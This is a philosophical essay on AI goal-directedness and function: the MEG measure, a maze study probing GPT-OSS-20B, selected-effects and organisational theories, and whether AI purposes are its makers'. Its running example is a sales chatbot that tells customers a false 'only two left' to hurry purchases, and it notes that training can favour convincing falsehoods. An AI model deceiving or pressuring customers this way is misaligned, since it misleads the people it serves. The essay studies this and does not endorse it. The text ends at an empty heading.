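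### Goal-directedness in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a measurement. Under their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps predict what it does.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal in the form of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. For every achievable level of success, one takes the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible in other respects. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.) The randomness keeps out unsupported assumptions about how the system would pursue the goal. One then finds which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and compares it with a blind guess that treats all actions as equally likely:

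MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's own policy, and q ranges over the maximally random policies. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information it depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of possible actions. E_π is the average over the system's behavior. For a single decision, q makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes more likely.

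Suppose there is one decision with two possible actions, and the agent takes the better one with probability p. The best predicting policy also gives that action probability p. With logarithms to base 2, the formula becomes

MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| How often the agent takes the better action | Calculation | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 | about 0.53 bits |
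| Half the time | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 bits |

A 10 per cent error rate lowers the score by nearly half. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so in their example a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, which is about 0.28 bits out of 1.

The formula gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. An agent that always takes the worse action scores a full bit, because its choices can be predicted perfectly by assuming it does the opposite of what would help. MacDermott et al. describe how to change this by adding a minus sign. A thermostat whose only choice is whether to switch a heater on or off also scores a full bit if it always chooses correctly, as does a person who watches a thermometer and works the switch by hand. They score the same because the measure is meant to detect a pattern in choices,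 whatever produces it.

An experiment in a small simulated world shows that behaviour can fit a goal other than the official one. The agent had to reach a target area while avoiding a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four. This made the task easier, so optimal behaviour was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at the whole target, and the score for that goal fell. The score stayed high when the researchers instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent was heading for the nearest target squares, as it would have if only those squares had been worth anything.

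MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for directedness at the step as at the outcome. For example, if a sales chatbot can affect its company's income only through completed purchases, it will score at least as high for purchases as for income. This holds even if income was the reason anyone wanted the purchases, so observers can't identify the final goal from the score.

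A further problem for language models is that any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way is maximally directed at its own actions, if the list of candidate goals is broad enough. We would therefore learn very little by measuring a chatbot against the text it produces. An investigator has to measure it against some effect of the text, such as purchases, and has to be able to run other policies in the same setting for comparison, so transcripts alone are not enough. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more generally that behavioural measures work less well when goals are coarse or underspecified, or when several agents are involved.

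### A language model in a maze

A system's score can also change in new situations, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a network might one day give more stable answers. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with looking inside the network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, they made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

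All of the model's moves were optimal on open floors, compared with 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is roughly what Nagel's plasticity requires, since the model could reach the goal from different starting points and did not depend on a familiar layout.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs on that grid, compared with 75.5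 per cent on the same grid without a key.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That is plausible, but the behaviour has several possible explanations. The model might have a weak goal of collecting keys, it might wrongly represent the key as necessary, or the letter K on the map might simply make moves in that direction more probable. Seventeen per cent is low for a goal that is so easy to pursue. Moving the key further away or blocking the direct route would show whether the model makes any effort to get it.

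The researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs, to read information from the network's internal activity. They trained one set to reconstruct the map. The better design identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but it reconstructed walls poorly. On 11 × 11 grids, it identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler linear probe.

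These blurred maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. A person who follows a bad map into a dead end is still trying to get somewhere, and in some sense the same could be true of the model. But in nearly every condition, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did. The researchers attribute this to forcing the probe to choose a single position each for the agent and the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, though this also makes any given move more likely to count as right.

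Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time using activity from the end of the model's written reasoning and 41.5 per cent using activity from before the reasoning began, against 25 per cent for a random guess. The earlier activity was more informative about longer plans, but not by much in absolute terms. The probe got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

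A probe can read a map from a model's internal activity even if the model does not use that map. The researchers tried to test whether the model used it by replacing parts of this activity with activity from an altered grid, in which they had moved the agent or the goal. The model's choices changed only when they made the replacement in every layer at once and at particular positions in the text. Replacing activity in single layers at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The study therefore gives good evidence that information about the goal is present, but much weaker evidence that a distinct internal goal steers the moves.

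### Outcomes and represented goals

The maze experiment was meant to distinguish two properties that the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025) defines in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*. He calls a system outcome-directed if its behaviour reliably brings about certain outcomes, and goal-directed if real internal representations of goals help produce that behaviour. A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly is outcome-directed. Shea's use of "goal-directed" is narrower than Nagel's, under which regulating the blood qualifies. Showing that GPT-OSS-20B is goal-directed in Shea's sense would require the causal evidence that the replacement experiment did not provide.

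Shea thinks an agent needs coherence, or unity of purpose, as well as represented goals. It should not keep undoing with one action what it was trying to achieve with another. In his example, a man at a buffet wants both food and the good opinion of his friends, and he has to trade these off fairly consistently. If he gorges himself at one moment and starves himself for his reputation at the next, he will achieve neither, however clever he is at pursuing each.

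Accounts that define goals by patterns of behaviour, as Dennett's does, guarantee coherence, because if a system's actions constantly undermined one another, there would be no pattern from which to attribute goals. Accounts based on real internal representations lack this guarantee, because a system could represent two goals and alternate between them, undoing its progress on one whenever it pursued the other. Shea therefore wants such accounts to include whatever keeps goals consistent, and he adds that the need grows as a system becomes better at choosing and controlling its behaviour. He treats coherence as a matter of degree and says that substantial incoherence is normal in people.

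The useless key is a small test of this. If the model wanted both the key and the goal square, we would expect it to take a short detour for the key but not a long one. It picked up the key in some runs and ignored it in others, which doesn't show that kind of trade-off, though some of the variation must come from randomness in how the software chose the model's words. A sales chatbot could fail such a test more obviously. It might persuade a customer to buy a kettle and then, when asked an innocent question about prices, recommend a cheaper shop. Each reply could come from a represented goal, the first to sell and the second to be helpful, without the chatbot having a purpose that covers both.

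### What observation can establish

If most of the kettle chatbot's conversations end in a purchase, that is only weak evidence that it is directed at selling, since many people who visit a kettle shop already want a kettle. Testers could learn more by sending it customers with different worries, interrupting a pitch that was working, or blocking the phrase "only two left". If its replies still led to purchases by new routes, they would be persistent and plastic. Testers would also have to distinguish selling from other results that usually accompany it, such as pleasing customers or prolonging conversations. They could use a customer who wants to cancel an order, whom the chatbot could please only by losing the sale, and one who is ready to pay immediately, so that a longer conversation would only delay the sale.

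Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, defend this experimental attitude for both evolved and engineered systems. They think we should decide whether something is goal-directed by testing it and seeing whether the description leads to new discoveries, not by relying on prior commitments about which words apply to which things. If the chatbot passed the tests, we could truthfully say, without crediting it with any beliefs, that its replies were directed at sales, and we could use this to predict what it would do with a new kind of customer.

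A system that behaves as if directed at a goal has a purpose in a thin sense, one that doesn't include a standard of success and failure. If a faulty thermostat always returns the room to 35 degrees when the dial is at 20, its behaviour fits the goal of 35 perfectly, and nothing in that behaviour shows that 35 is a mistake.

Nahas concludes from the history of cybernetics that an account of purpose must include an agent to whom the goal belongs, and that machines get their goals only from the people who make and use them. He is right that feedback doesn't supply the missing standard. But the torpedo will turn towards the noise whoever owns its goal, so a sailor on the ship has good reason to take that behaviour into account even if the purpose is someone else's.

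Inferring beliefs from behaviour is difficult even with people. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines that Ashwin buys lilies to cheer up Sarah, who likes them. On one theory, her liking lilies is his reason because he believes that she likes them. On another, it is his reason because whatever produced his action works properly only if she likes them. On both theories, Ashwin has beliefs and means to cheer her up. The same facts could explain his actions on both theories in every case, so watching him buy more lilies would not tell us which theory was right.

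Behaviour can still make some internal explanations much more likely than others. If the kettle chatbot says "only two left" only to customers who cannot see the true stock figure, the cause could be an intention to mislead, or a learned rule that links the phrase to a hidden figure and contains nothing about what the customer believes. To distinguish these explanations, testers could leave the figure hidden and have the customer mention having counted the kettles in the warehouse.

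## Can training give a model functions, as natural selection gives them to organs?

Watching which outcomes a system reaches does not show which outcomes would count as failures. A heart that stops has failed, even though nobody designed it and it can't think about its purpose. Since the 1970s, many philosophers of biology have looked to a thing's history for a standard for failure. A trained model also has a history, so the same account might apply to it.

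### Pumping and noise

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both result from having a heart, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they thump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. The second condition, that the effect must result from the thing's being there, excludes a different sort of case. Oxygen is in the blood because it combines with haemoglobin, but combining is how it got there and not a result of its being there, so Wright denied that this was the oxygen's function.

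In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that doesn't refer to a part's history. A part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that an investigator wants to explain. The heart's pumping has a function because it contributes to the circulation of blood, and its noise has one relative to a clinic because it helps the clinic detect heart disease. Researchers who switch off parts of a neural network and record what changes are finding causal roles of this kind. But if a part stops making its usual contribution, its role has only changed, and the account gives no grounds for calling this a malfunction.

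Garson argues in *How to be a function pluralist* that a single discipline can use several concepts of function. He disagrees with philosophers who assign history-based functions to evolutionary biology and causal roles to fields such as neuroscience and psychology. AI research seems able to use both concepts, since researchers can sensibly ask what a part of a model does and why training left it there.

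In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected effects theory, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. Biologists think that zebras have stripes today because stripes deterred biting flies, which helped striped zebras leave more offspring than plain ones.

The theory also allows a trait to have a function it can't perform, because the function depends on the trait's history rather than its present condition. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Success can even be rare, as with sperm, most of which never reach an egg although that is their function.

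### A duplicate with no past

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning destroys a man in a swamp and by coincidence rearranges a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and talks to the man's friends. Its heart pumps blood, but it has no ancestors whose hearts were selected for doing so. The selected effects theory therefore implies that the heart has no function and would not have malfunctioned if it stopped the next day, which is hard to accept.

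The problem also affects thought and meaning, because many philosophers use functions to explain how mental states can be about things. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998) calls such theories controversial because they make the content of an organism's present states depend on its past. In an online discussion, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant suggested that the copy's thoughts do have meaning because we can best understand them as if something had optimised them to match the world. Another replied that this abandons the theory, since the history no longer explains the meaning. The reply seems right, because predicting a thing as if it had a history is a strategy like Dennett's and requires no actual history.

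Defenders usually respond by comparing the theory to the claim that water is H₂O. They say the theory identifies what functions are in the actual world, so our reactions to an imaginary duplicate don't refute it.

The duplicate has an exact counterpart in computing. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file with the same weights as the kettle chatbot. The two programs would produce the same replies to the same customers, but only the trained one would have selected functions. (An ordinary copy of the chatbot does have them, because its weights result from the original's training.) For prediction alone, the two programs should be treated alike. A selected function explains why a program has a disposition, whereas the random program has its dispositions by luck.

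### What training keeps

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents of these theories usually take an item's function to be what it was selected for by natural selection "or some other similar process". Whether training is similar enough to natural selection depends on how training works.

Researchers call the prediction error that pre-training reduces the "loss". For each batch of text, the algorithm calculates, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and adjusts each weight accordingly:

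new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, w is the weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The algorithm lowers a weight if raising it would increase the loss, and raises the weight if doing so would reduce the loss. It then repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, on another batch.

A pattern of weights tends to last if disturbing it would increase the loss, because later updates push the weights back toward that pattern. The algorithm overwrites patterns that increase the loss. Patterns that don't affect the loss may stay, or may shrink if the developers have added a penalty on large weights.

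Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a network that discarded memorised answers in this way. It was learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. At first it memorised its training examples, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. It then developed a general method that places numbers on a circle and adds them there, and afterwards it lost the memorised answers.

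Some features of a trained network are more like the noise of the heart. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which also used modular addition, found the same computation in circuits that ranged from a few neurons to nearly the whole network, depending on the rule for adjusting weights. The task explains why the network performs that computation, but not how many neurons take part.

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection, because it makes the more successful replies more common. Suppose the kettle chatbot says "only two left" in half of its training conversations and "it also comes in blue" in the other half. Customers buy in 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Since only a purchase earns the reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. A common method strengthens or weakens each reply in proportion to its reward minus this average. The average push is then:

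- "only two left": 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.7 × 0.25 = +0.05
- "it also comes in blue": 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.05

Over many conversations, the chatbot makes the claim about stock more often and the remark about colour less often. If it always said "Great choice!" just before "only two left", training would also strengthen the greeting because of the words that came with it, even if the greeting itself had no effect on sales.

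### Where the comparison with natural selection fails

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes a simple learner that keeps a separate number for each possible response and increases that number whenever the response succeeds. If we treat the numbers as the shares of different types in a population, success corresponds to reproduction, and the learner changes as a population does under natural selection. A language model, however, uses the same weights to produce all its phrases, so an update that favours one phrase can change the probability of many others.

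Goldstein and Levinstein see the main difference between natural selection and training as that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this doesn't matter, since both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They are probably right about randomness, but there is a subtler difference. Gradient descent changes a weight because of what the change *would* do, whereas a selected effect is something that earlier versions of a trait actually did. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe training methods as checking whether small changes "would have made the score lower or higher".

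This gap narrows considerably because training takes many steps. A half-formed pattern that already reduces the loss on one batch affects how the algorithm adjusts it on the next, so the finished pattern exists partly because of what earlier versions did. The connection is more direct in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot actually said "only two left" and the customer actually bought a kettle.

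The two remaining objections are that training has no population and no reproduction. Zebras compete with other zebras and pass on their stripes, but gradient descent normally revises a single set of weights throughout. *The New Associationism* (2026) contrasts gradient descent with searches that evaluate whole hypotheses. Gradient descent also does not score complete rival networks and discard the losers. But training has one advantage over natural selection, which is that it clearly helps to explain why a particular network behaves as it does. Philosophers dispute whether natural selection explains why a particular zebra has stripes or only why stripes are common among zebras.

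### Babies, rocks and waterholes

Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops the requirement of reproduction. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that helped its bearer reproduce more, or simply last longer, than others in a population. Neurons do not have offspring, but some outlast others because of how they connect. A baby may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, and the piercing cry then becomes a habit. The kettle chatbot's case is very similar, except that a purchase, rather than the father's arrival, reinforces the behavior.

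The obvious objection is that a property can help a thing last without having that function. Soft rocks on a beach wear away, while hard ones remain because they resist erosion. But resisting erosion isn't the hard rocks' function, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered that rocks on a beach are not a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Critics replied by imagining rocks in a tumbler, which grind one another down. Garson now requires the members of a population to affect one another's prospects through their use of a shared resource, as animals do at a waterhole.

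A chatbot's possible replies arguably meet this requirement. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so one reply can become more likely only if others become less likely. A similar argument might work for the parts of a network. Once one part has removed most of the error on some examples, training does little to strengthen another part that would have helped with the same examples, because little error remains. But where one pattern of weights ends and another begins depends partly on how researchers choose to divide the network, whereas animals at a waterhole are separate individuals whether or not anyone studies them. Garson wants functions to be independent of such choices. His theory therefore removes the problem about reproduction. It probably also removes the problem about populations for whole behaviours such as stock phrases, but it is less convincing for the parts of a network.

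Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses the objection that Millikan's theory cannot give functions to new traits. Millikan's answer is that a new item can derive a function from whatever produced it. If a brain mechanism has the function of making useful connections, a connection it makes today also has a function, even if no earlier brain contained one like it. Similarly, engineers reuse training algorithms because the algorithms produce capable networks, so the parts of a network might derive functions from the algorithm even if they never competed with one another.

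Shea avoids the need for a population more directly. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that he recognises three processes that can stabilise a disposition and so give it a function: natural selection, contribution to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. Only a theory that requires copying and does not allow derived functions would exclude trained networks altogether.

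### Functions about text and functions about the world

If training does give a model functions, we still need to say what those functions are. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. They add that training a model to predict text can select for tracking the world. For example, a network that represents some physics will be better at predicting the words of a physics textbook.

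In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. A prediction is correct if it matches the document, so the standard for predicting tokens lies within the text. They think that training on human feedback can add a standard outside the text. People rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the algorithm adjusts the first model to score well with the second. If truth affected the scores, they argue, the model acquired the function of making true statements and fails to perform it when it makes a false one.

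The functions a model gains from training depend on exactly what the feedback was about. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to a robot gives it no function concerning apples. By the same reasoning, the kettle chatbot has a function that extends beyond text, because its reward depended on whether people bought kettles.

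Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, is doubtful about both stages of training, pre-training on prediction and later training on human feedback. A network could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so success at prediction doesn't require a function that involves the world. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a compatible result for an older and simpler method of turning words into lists of numbers, arguing that the lists describe the contexts in which words appear. Grindrod finds it odd that human feedback, a "relatively marginal" stage of training, should be decisive when pre-training gives models most of their abilities.

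The point about prediction is stronger than the point about feedback. A habit's function depends on what explains it, and pre-training may have taught the chatbot English while a short later stage explains why it talks about stock levels. Reinforcement learning has also become a much larger part of training since Grindrod wrote.

Grindrod proposes that a model's words already have functions. In Millikan's theory of language, people keep using a word or a type of sentence because it is useful to both speaker and hearer. They keep making statements because statements give hearers true beliefs often enough. Grindrod argues that a language model, unlike an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand, is part of this history because it has learned from an enormous record of where and why people use their words. If so, a false "only two left" fails to perform the function of a statement, even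 when it does what the shop's training selected it to do.

### Is a chatbot still a next-word predictor?

Grzankowski and colleagues respond to the common claim that a language model "just" predicts the next word by arguing that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water, and although many people use it as a lubricant, the basic product seems to have stayed much the same. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that WD-40 is still just a water displacer, because its new use never guided its development. Chatbots are like Play-Doh in this respect, since developers adjust their weights to make them better at answering questions and giving advice.

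They also argue that "it predicts the next word" explains too little. Suppose one model can give correct answers about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg, and another can do the reverse. Both predict the next word, so prediction alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

A further reason is that a prediction can be accurate only if there is something for it to match. A training document contains the actual next word, but there is no such word when a finished chatbot writes a new reply. After the shop's training, an unusual phrase that sells kettles is better than a typical one that doesn't, which makes little sense if the standard is still accurate prediction.

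The change may be only partial, though. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, which preserves some of the old standard. Parts of the network that handle spelling, for example, may have changed very little. The function of the whole model can change while many of its parts still do what pre-training selected them for.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues against looking to training history for an AI system's functions. Like Fourie, it treats AI systems as artefacts, whose functions depend on what people design, deploy or use them to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has what the paper calls the deployment function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded. By this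 standard, WD-40 does have the function of lubricating, because people use it for that.

The paper argues that a part of a neural network has a function if it contributes to what people use the whole system for. Nobody needs to intend the part to do what it does, which matters because nobody knows what most parts of a network do. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted the concrete to last, and the minerals contribute to that, so forming plates is the minerals' function. Unlike a part with a causal role in Cummins's sense, a part with this kind of function malfunctions if it fails to contribute, because the system is supposed to do the job. The paper adds that researchers who study the insides of models usually care about the tasks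 people use them for now, not about what happened during training.

This is a good account of what counts as failure for a user, but it gives up Wright's first condition, because a use that began yesterday can't explain why a part is there. Suppose a pharmacy takes over the kettle chatbot to tell patients which medicines are in stock, and it tells them "only two left" when the shelves are full. This is a failure given the chatbot's new use. But to understand why it happens and what retraining would have to undo, the pharmacy needs to know that the phrase once helped sell kettles.

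### Flies, specks and sales

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Where its ancestors lived, most of these were flies, so the same history supports at least two descriptions of what selection favoured. If the frog's visual signal has the function of detecting flies, a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made a mistake. If the function is to detect small, dark, moving things, the signal was correct even though the frog caught no food. Neander favoured the second description for the similar case of toads, because it fits what their visual system responds to. Millikan looks instead at what uses the signal. Snapping helps a frog only if it catches food, so on her view the signal is about food.

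A trained system's function can be unclear in the same way. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank's neural network that gives each applicant a credit score. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting the weights until its scores came close to those of human assessors. The network's function might be to measure creditworthiness or to reproduce the assessors' opinions. If the assessors were prejudiced against some applicants, copying the prejudice would have brought the network's scores closer to theirs, which is a reason to think its function is to reproduce their opinions.

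A similar doubt applies to the claim that human feedback selects for truth, because raters can reward only what seems true to them. Goldstein and Levinstein say the immediate pressure on language models is towards "plausible or pleasant" continuations. Whenever raters preferred a convincing falsehood to an awkward truth, training favoured being convincing.

The kettle chatbot's "only two left" could have at least three functions: to inform customers about the stock, to sell kettles, or to earn a high score. The same conversation can count as a success under one of these functions and a failure under another.

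| What happens | To inform | To sell | To score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kettles are left, and the customer leaves without buying | Success | Failure | Failure |
| The warehouse is full, and the customer buys | Failure | Success | Success |
| The warehouse is full, nobody buys, and a software fault records a sale | Failure | Failure | Success |

Training records can help us choose between these possible functions. If the phrase earned as much when it was false as when it was true, then its truth was not a reason training kept it, and we can rule out informing as its function. The result would have been different if customers had been able to see the stock figure and had walked away from false claims. Biologists have to guess at such details for frogs, but a developer can record every training conversation.

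Selling and scoring well are harder to separate, because if every recorded sale was real, they always occurred together in training. Although the score is what directly changed the weights, scoring well need not be the phrase's only function. Everything that training strengthened, it strengthened because of the score, just as natural selection favoured every adaptation because it helped organisms or their genes to leave more copies. We still say that the heart's function is to pump blood, because that is its particular contribution. The phrase's particular contribution was to make customers hurry, which led to purchases and therefore rewards. If a software fault had recorded false sales throughout training, and the phrase had earned its rewards that way, purchases would not be part of this explanation.

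Even perfect training records would leave the phrase's function partly indeterminate. Suppose a customer believes the claim, hurries, and buys the kettle from another shop. Customers in training responded the same way, except at the last step. Whether the phrase has failed depends on whether we count its function as making customers believe the claim, hurry, or buy from the original shop, and the training history includes all three.

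But the training history does exclude many answers, and it supplies a standard for malfunction, which behaviour alone could not. Suppose some of the chatbot's weights become corrupted, and it starts saying "only two left" to people who have already paid and logged off. The phrase no longer has any of the effects that caused training to retain it. It is malfunctioning in the same sense as a heart that fails to pump, even if the chatbot has never represented a customer, a kettle or a sale. This standard doesn't depend on honesty. If the warehouse is full and the phrase makes a customer rush to buy, it has performed its function, just as a harmless fly's wasp-like stripes perform theirs when a bird leaves it alone.

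## Are an AI system's purposes its own or its makers'?

If training gave the chatbot's "only two left" the function of selling kettles, it did so through a reward that the shop chose, so the purpose may seem to belong to the shop rather than to the chatbot. Shea (2026) defends a careful version of this view in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, and sets it out in full in *Mind & Language*. He holds that AI agents act for purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which merely cause things. But he thinks people currently impose these purposes from outside, even when an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not want, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He denies that the difference is "organocentric" and thinks a machine could come to have purposes of its own. He sees "tiny hints" of this already.

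A system can contain a goal without having a purpose of its own. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests of whether a system really stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to. A system could pass these tests even if the goal were somebody else's. The unity of purpose that Shea (2026) asks of AI agents in *Representation and Agency* is not enough either, since a chatbot could be perfectly consistent in serving a shop's purposes.

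Shea draws the distinction because purposes in nature arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and he thinks current AI systems lack this synergy. One way to understand it is as a loop in which the result of a behaviour helps to explain why the behaviour continues. A fox hunts, the food keeps it alive, and it hunts again. But when the kettle chatbot makes a sale, the money goes to the shop, and the chatbot's weights are the same as if the customer had left.

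The loop needs a further condition, because training also makes successful behaviour more common. The chatbot got into the habit of saying "Only two left" because it led to purchases, just as the baby got into the habit of crying piercingly because it brought the father. The difference must lie in why the result counts as a success. The father's arrival is good for the baby, who needs feeding. A purchase counted as a success for the chatbot only because the shop chose to reward it, and the shop could have used the same software to reward lost sales.

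### A tree, a watch and a torpedo

Immanuel Kant drew a similar contrast in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He called a living thing a natural purpose, meaning roughly that it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree makes its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so stripping them off repeatedly would kill it. The parts of a watch also depend on one another, since one wheel drives the next. But no wheel makes another, and a watch doesn't replace a missing part or repair itself. A watchmaker has to make and repair the parts, and the watchmaker's plan explains why each one is there.

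Kant thought that people can make sense of organisms only by judging them as if they were organised for an end. He thought that this guides research without establishing what produced the organisms, and he didn't claim to have discovered purposes in nature. Shea makes the stronger claim that organisms do have purposes, of a different kind from those of AI systems.

In the 1950s the philosopher Hans Jonas criticised cybernetics, accusing Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it but has no stake in the result. It can lie in a storeroom for years and remain a torpedo, whereas an animal must keep taking in food and air to stay alive. Nahas traces this comparison between organisms and artefacts through the twentieth century, when philosophers returned to it repeatedly.

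Jonas is right that most machines survive being switched off, but some animals can survive a similar pause. Tardigrades can dry out until their metabolism almost stops, and revive years later when they get wet. A dried tardigrade does no more to preserve itself than a torpedo in a storeroom, but it will have to feed itself once it revives. Jonas's point therefore has to be about what a thing must do to last, not about whether it can pause.

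"Stake" is also ambiguous. It may mean that an animal cares what happens to it, which requires a mind, or only that the animal will cease to exist if it fails. The weaker sense applies to plants too.

### Parts that keep the whole going

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno built a theory of function on the weaker sense in 2009. On their organisational account, a trait has a function if three conditions hold:

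1. The trait helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system has different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart in repair. A candle flame partly fits this pattern, since its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it has no parts with separate jobs and so no functions. The water cycle also seems to sustain itself, since rain fills the sea and vapour from the sea falls again as rain, which might mean that Aristotle's winter rain has a purpose after all. Defenders of the account reply that the cycle doesn't produce the things that channel it, such as the sun's heat and the slopes of the hills, whereas an organism makes its own blood vessels and membranes.

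This account does not require a history of selection. The heart of the man assembled by lightning in a swamp would have the function of pumping as soon as his body began to maintain itself, which is a more intuitive result than the selected effects theory gives. But the account has trouble explaining failure. A heart that has stopped completely no longer helps to maintain anything, so it seems to lose its function just when we want to say that it has failed to perform that function.

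Reproduction is another difficulty, since sperm do nothing to keep a man alive. Mossio and his colleagues answer that the organisation can span several generations. Woodford instead denies that reproduction serves any purpose, as part of an argument that evolutionary biology is not the ultimate explanation of purposiveness in nature.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) restates the organisational idea in Aristotle's vocabulary, treating his four causes as roles in an explanation rather than as additional forces. An enzyme is an efficient cause because it brings about a chemical reaction, but this doesn't explain how the cell keeps a supply of working enzymes. The enzyme's final cause is its contribution to maintaining the organisation that makes the enzyme possible. The final cause of a hammer, thermostat or engine usually comes from a designer or user. Time matters in this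 theory because the structures that maintain an organism decay and the organism has to rebuild them, some within minutes and others over years.

They don't think this internal kind of final cause is enough by itself to distinguish every organism from every possible machine. They reserve the word "agency" for systems that also anticipate what may happen and adjust how they interact with their surroundings accordingly. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) uses the word much more broadly, for a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A chatbot that can take orders and issue refunds has agency in that sense, whether its purposes are its own or its makers'.

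A shop's chatbot depends on sales only through the shop's decisions, whereas a spider depends directly on flies. The shop will presumably switch off a chatbot that sells nothing, but it could keep an unsuccessful one for sentimental reasons or delete a successful one because a cheaper model had come out. Relying on someone else's decisions can't be what disqualifies the chatbot from having its own purposes, because dairy cows also live only as long as farmers keep them. But a cow's digestion and circulation rebuild the cow every day, while the chatbot's replies do nothing to maintain the chatbot. If they maintain anything, it is the shop, which uses the income to pay for staff, stock and electricity. Someone who extended the organisational account to businesses could say that the chatbot is for selling as a heart is for pumping. The chatbot would then be part of something that has purposes,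 without having purposes of its own.

### Goals that nobody wanted

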